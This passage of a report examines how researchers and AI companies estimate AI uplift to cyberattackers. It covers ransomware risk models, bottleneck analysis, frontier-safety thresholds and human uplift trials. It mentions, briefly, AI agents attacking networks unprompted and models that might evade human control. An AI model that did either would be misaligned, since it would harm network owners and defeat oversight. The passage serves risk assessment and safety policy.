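The first column is the paper's baseline. The harm is $650,000 in recovery costs plus a ransom of $165,000, which is an average over all victims, only about 30 per cent of whom pay. The second column multiplies the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way. The other four steps stay the same because the researchers didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time.

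Except for the chance of the whole attack, no estimate in the table rises by as much as a quarter, but together the increases more than double the harm. This is only a rough illustration. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound because it ignores how far each value could be from the truth.

In their full simulation with the AI of late 2025, 90 per cent of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, and the baseline of $102 million is well inside it. The most common result was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline. This does not show that AI made no difference, because the long upper tail puts the average well above the most common result, and the baseline came from a simple multiplication rather than a simulation.

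Much of the uncertainty was already in the model's baseline estimates, which exclude the effects of AI. For example, the figure of 200 attacks a year is a compromise between three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, so there was little data for choosing between the calculations.

The human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6 per cent on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Some of the human estimates look unreliable too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

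The workshop showed why the experts disagreed. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, pointing out that the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected AI to take over the slowest technical work, which would let existing groups attack many more companies. But some thought groups might hold back to avoid attention. Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how criminals would use the time AI saved them.

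### Results across the nine scenarios

The models estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Estimated harm fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled hackers.

But part of the fall came from the method. The simulated experts sometimes gave a narrower, more symmetrical range than the baseline, without the baseline's long upper tail, and this lowered the average. The result is poor evidence that AI makes elite hackers less effective. In the models, neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently gained more from AI.

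The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario. The simulated experts thought the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's finding that AI mainly added speed and volume to the attacks of autumn 2026.

The benchmarks are also poor measures of some parts of an attack. Neither tests ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. Solving these is little evidence that an AI could persuade a company to pay. The researchers also assume in their models that attackers can get around any safeguards and that defenders don't improve their security in response to AI.

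Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and for checking how much a conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much AI reduces an attacker's costs instead of estimating total harm. They compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. In their comparison, the basket contains typical attacks, and the prices are what each stage of an attack costs the attacker.

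They based their choice of seven typical attack chains on the 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI, public reports of major incidents and advice from security experts. The chains include phishing, malware, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

For each stage of a chain, they consider the time, labour and specialist knowledge it normally requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then look for bottleneck steps that AI could make much faster or easier. In phishing, one bottleneck is gathering information about the victim. In an attack that uses a previously unknown flaw, one is finding the flaw, which can take specialists months. The final task is to test AI on those steps and combine the savings in time and effort into a single score, giving more weight to the most common or damaging attacks.

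An average score across the steps of an attack can hide how much time an AI saves the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, with 80 spent finding a flaw and five on each of four other steps. An AI that halves the time for the four short steps saves 10 hours, while one that halves only the time to find the flaw saves 40, even though it helps with a single step.

The Gemini agent's results were similarly uneven. It solved 40 per cent of the challenges that tested avoiding detection and related skills, 30 per cent of those on writing malware, and about 6 per cent of those on exploiting flaws. An attacker who can already get into a network but keeps getting caught might gain a lot from the agent's help with avoiding detection, but one who struggles to get in would gain little from it.

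In the ransomware scenario, the value of AI help also depends on which step it improves. Attackers fail to run their malicious code half the time, so an AI that made this step certain to succeed would double the number of successful attacks. They already find the data they want 85 per cent of the time, so making that step certain would increase the number of successful attacks by only 18 per cent.

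Irregular argues that tests of complete attacks are biased towards autonomy because they can miss progress on the steps that hold human attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises companies to look for bottlenecks when they work out how people could misuse a model.

However, Google's published results only partly follow the plan. They show how often an agent succeeded alone, but not how much AI reduces the cost. To measure that reduction, researchers would have to run a small uplift trial, timing people on the bottleneck step with and without AI.

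### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have policies that call for extra protection when a model has dangerous abilities. The policies differ in whether they count what a model can do alone, the help it gives to people, or both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels, High and Critical. As Irregular summarises it, a model is High for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model can therefore reach High through its own abilities or through the help it gives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts more emphasis on people. Its definition of cyber risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing their potential impact.

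OpenAI acts before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first model to be treated that way, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack.

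OpenAI took the same approach to the higher level, Critical, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. So OpenAI will act on this kind of evidence without a trial showing how much the model helps attackers.

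It is less clear which test results are enough. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. The commentary also expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially for cyber.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold doesn't specify who receives the help, whereas Google's equivalent threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to people with low to medium resources.

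Google accepts a broader range of evidence than the definition suggests. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds intended to give warning before a model reaches the level. These can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. Google tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, since an attacker would do the same. A test of an agent working alone can therefore count as evidence of uplift, and the framework doesn't require a human trial.

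Google also uses a second baseline when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold. It can consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case releasing one more may add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company does it, total uplift can keep growing even though each new model looks almost harmless compared with the last.

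*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the AI governance organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement. Google says it may involve outside experts as needed, but does not say when it will do so or what information they will get.

Irregular says Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds comparable to OpenAI's, with similar criteria. The thresholds would then cover both a model's own abilities and its help to attackers. But Irregular doesn't specify what test result or human evidence would lead Anthropic to decide that a model had crossed one.

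### What became of Google's autonomy level

Google used to have separate cyber levels for uplift and for autonomy, meaning attacks a model could carry out by itself. It published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) said the September revision sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest controls. By April 2026 only the uplift level remained.

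Dropping the autonomy level doesn't necessarily leave a gap. If a criminal can start an agent that carries out a whole attack, the agent's ability counts as uplift to the criminal, which is the reasoning behind the delegation floor. An agent that attacked without anyone asking it to would not count as uplift, but Google covers that danger in the part of its framework on models that might evade human control.

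But a single level makes the company's judgement harder to check. Outsiders can test whether an agent can take over a network alone, but to test whether a model causes additional harm at severe scale, they would need to know who has the model, what those people could do without it and how many more attacks they would attempt, all of which Murray and colleagues found very uncertain.

### Whether human trials are worth the cost

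If companies can apply their thresholds without human trials, the trials may not be worth paying for. They are expensive, and some are impossible. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers spy on real targets. Trials can also test only existing models, whereas experts can estimate how much a future model would help attackers if it could do harder test tasks.

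The delay in publishing results is also a serious problem. RAND finished its trial in January 2026, but Aguirre and colleagues didn't publish the results until 28 May. By then GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, was about nine months old. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and that a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76 per cent in November, while the trial was under way. RAND itself had retested the challenges with newer models a month before it published the trial.

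The risk models are also slow to build but easier to update. Once experts have said what each test task implies, analysts can enter a new AI model's score without asking them again. This stops working once an AI can do the hardest tasks in the benchmark, because further improvement no longer changes the estimate.

The case for trials is that a benchmark score doesn't show who gains from a model or by how much. Murray and colleagues agree that researchers should ideally measure attackers' success with and without AI directly. They used expert opinion because no data connects benchmark scores to uplift. Without such data, even close agreement among their nine experts wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate.

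Aguirre and colleagues therefore want researchers to make studies of people working with AI a standard part of testing. They also recommend that policymakers require developers to report the uplift their models could provide, and that measurement focus on bottleneck tasks. A company might meet the reporting requirement with an expert estimate rather than a trial of each model, unless the rules said otherwise.

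A trial needs many more people, and so costs much more, when the effect it is looking for is small. Ten people in each group might be enough for a trial of novices with agents, but the gains in the ransomware scenario are small at each step. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 61 per cent in the chance of running malicious code, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group. That is about four times as many people as RAND recruited in total, and the trial would test only one row of the table. Trials are therefore a practical way to study novices with agents but a poor way to study small gains among skilled criminals, even though several small gains can add up to a large one.

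A trial also takes too long to inform decisions about a new model. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of seeing the test results. But trials of older models could still show whether the estimates behind such decisions are sound. Researchers could give experts the test scores of the models in RAND's trial, without the trial's results, and ask them to predict how much novices would gain on each challenge. If the experts consistently predicted too much or too little, analysts could correct their estimates for newer models, even if nobody still used the models in the trial.
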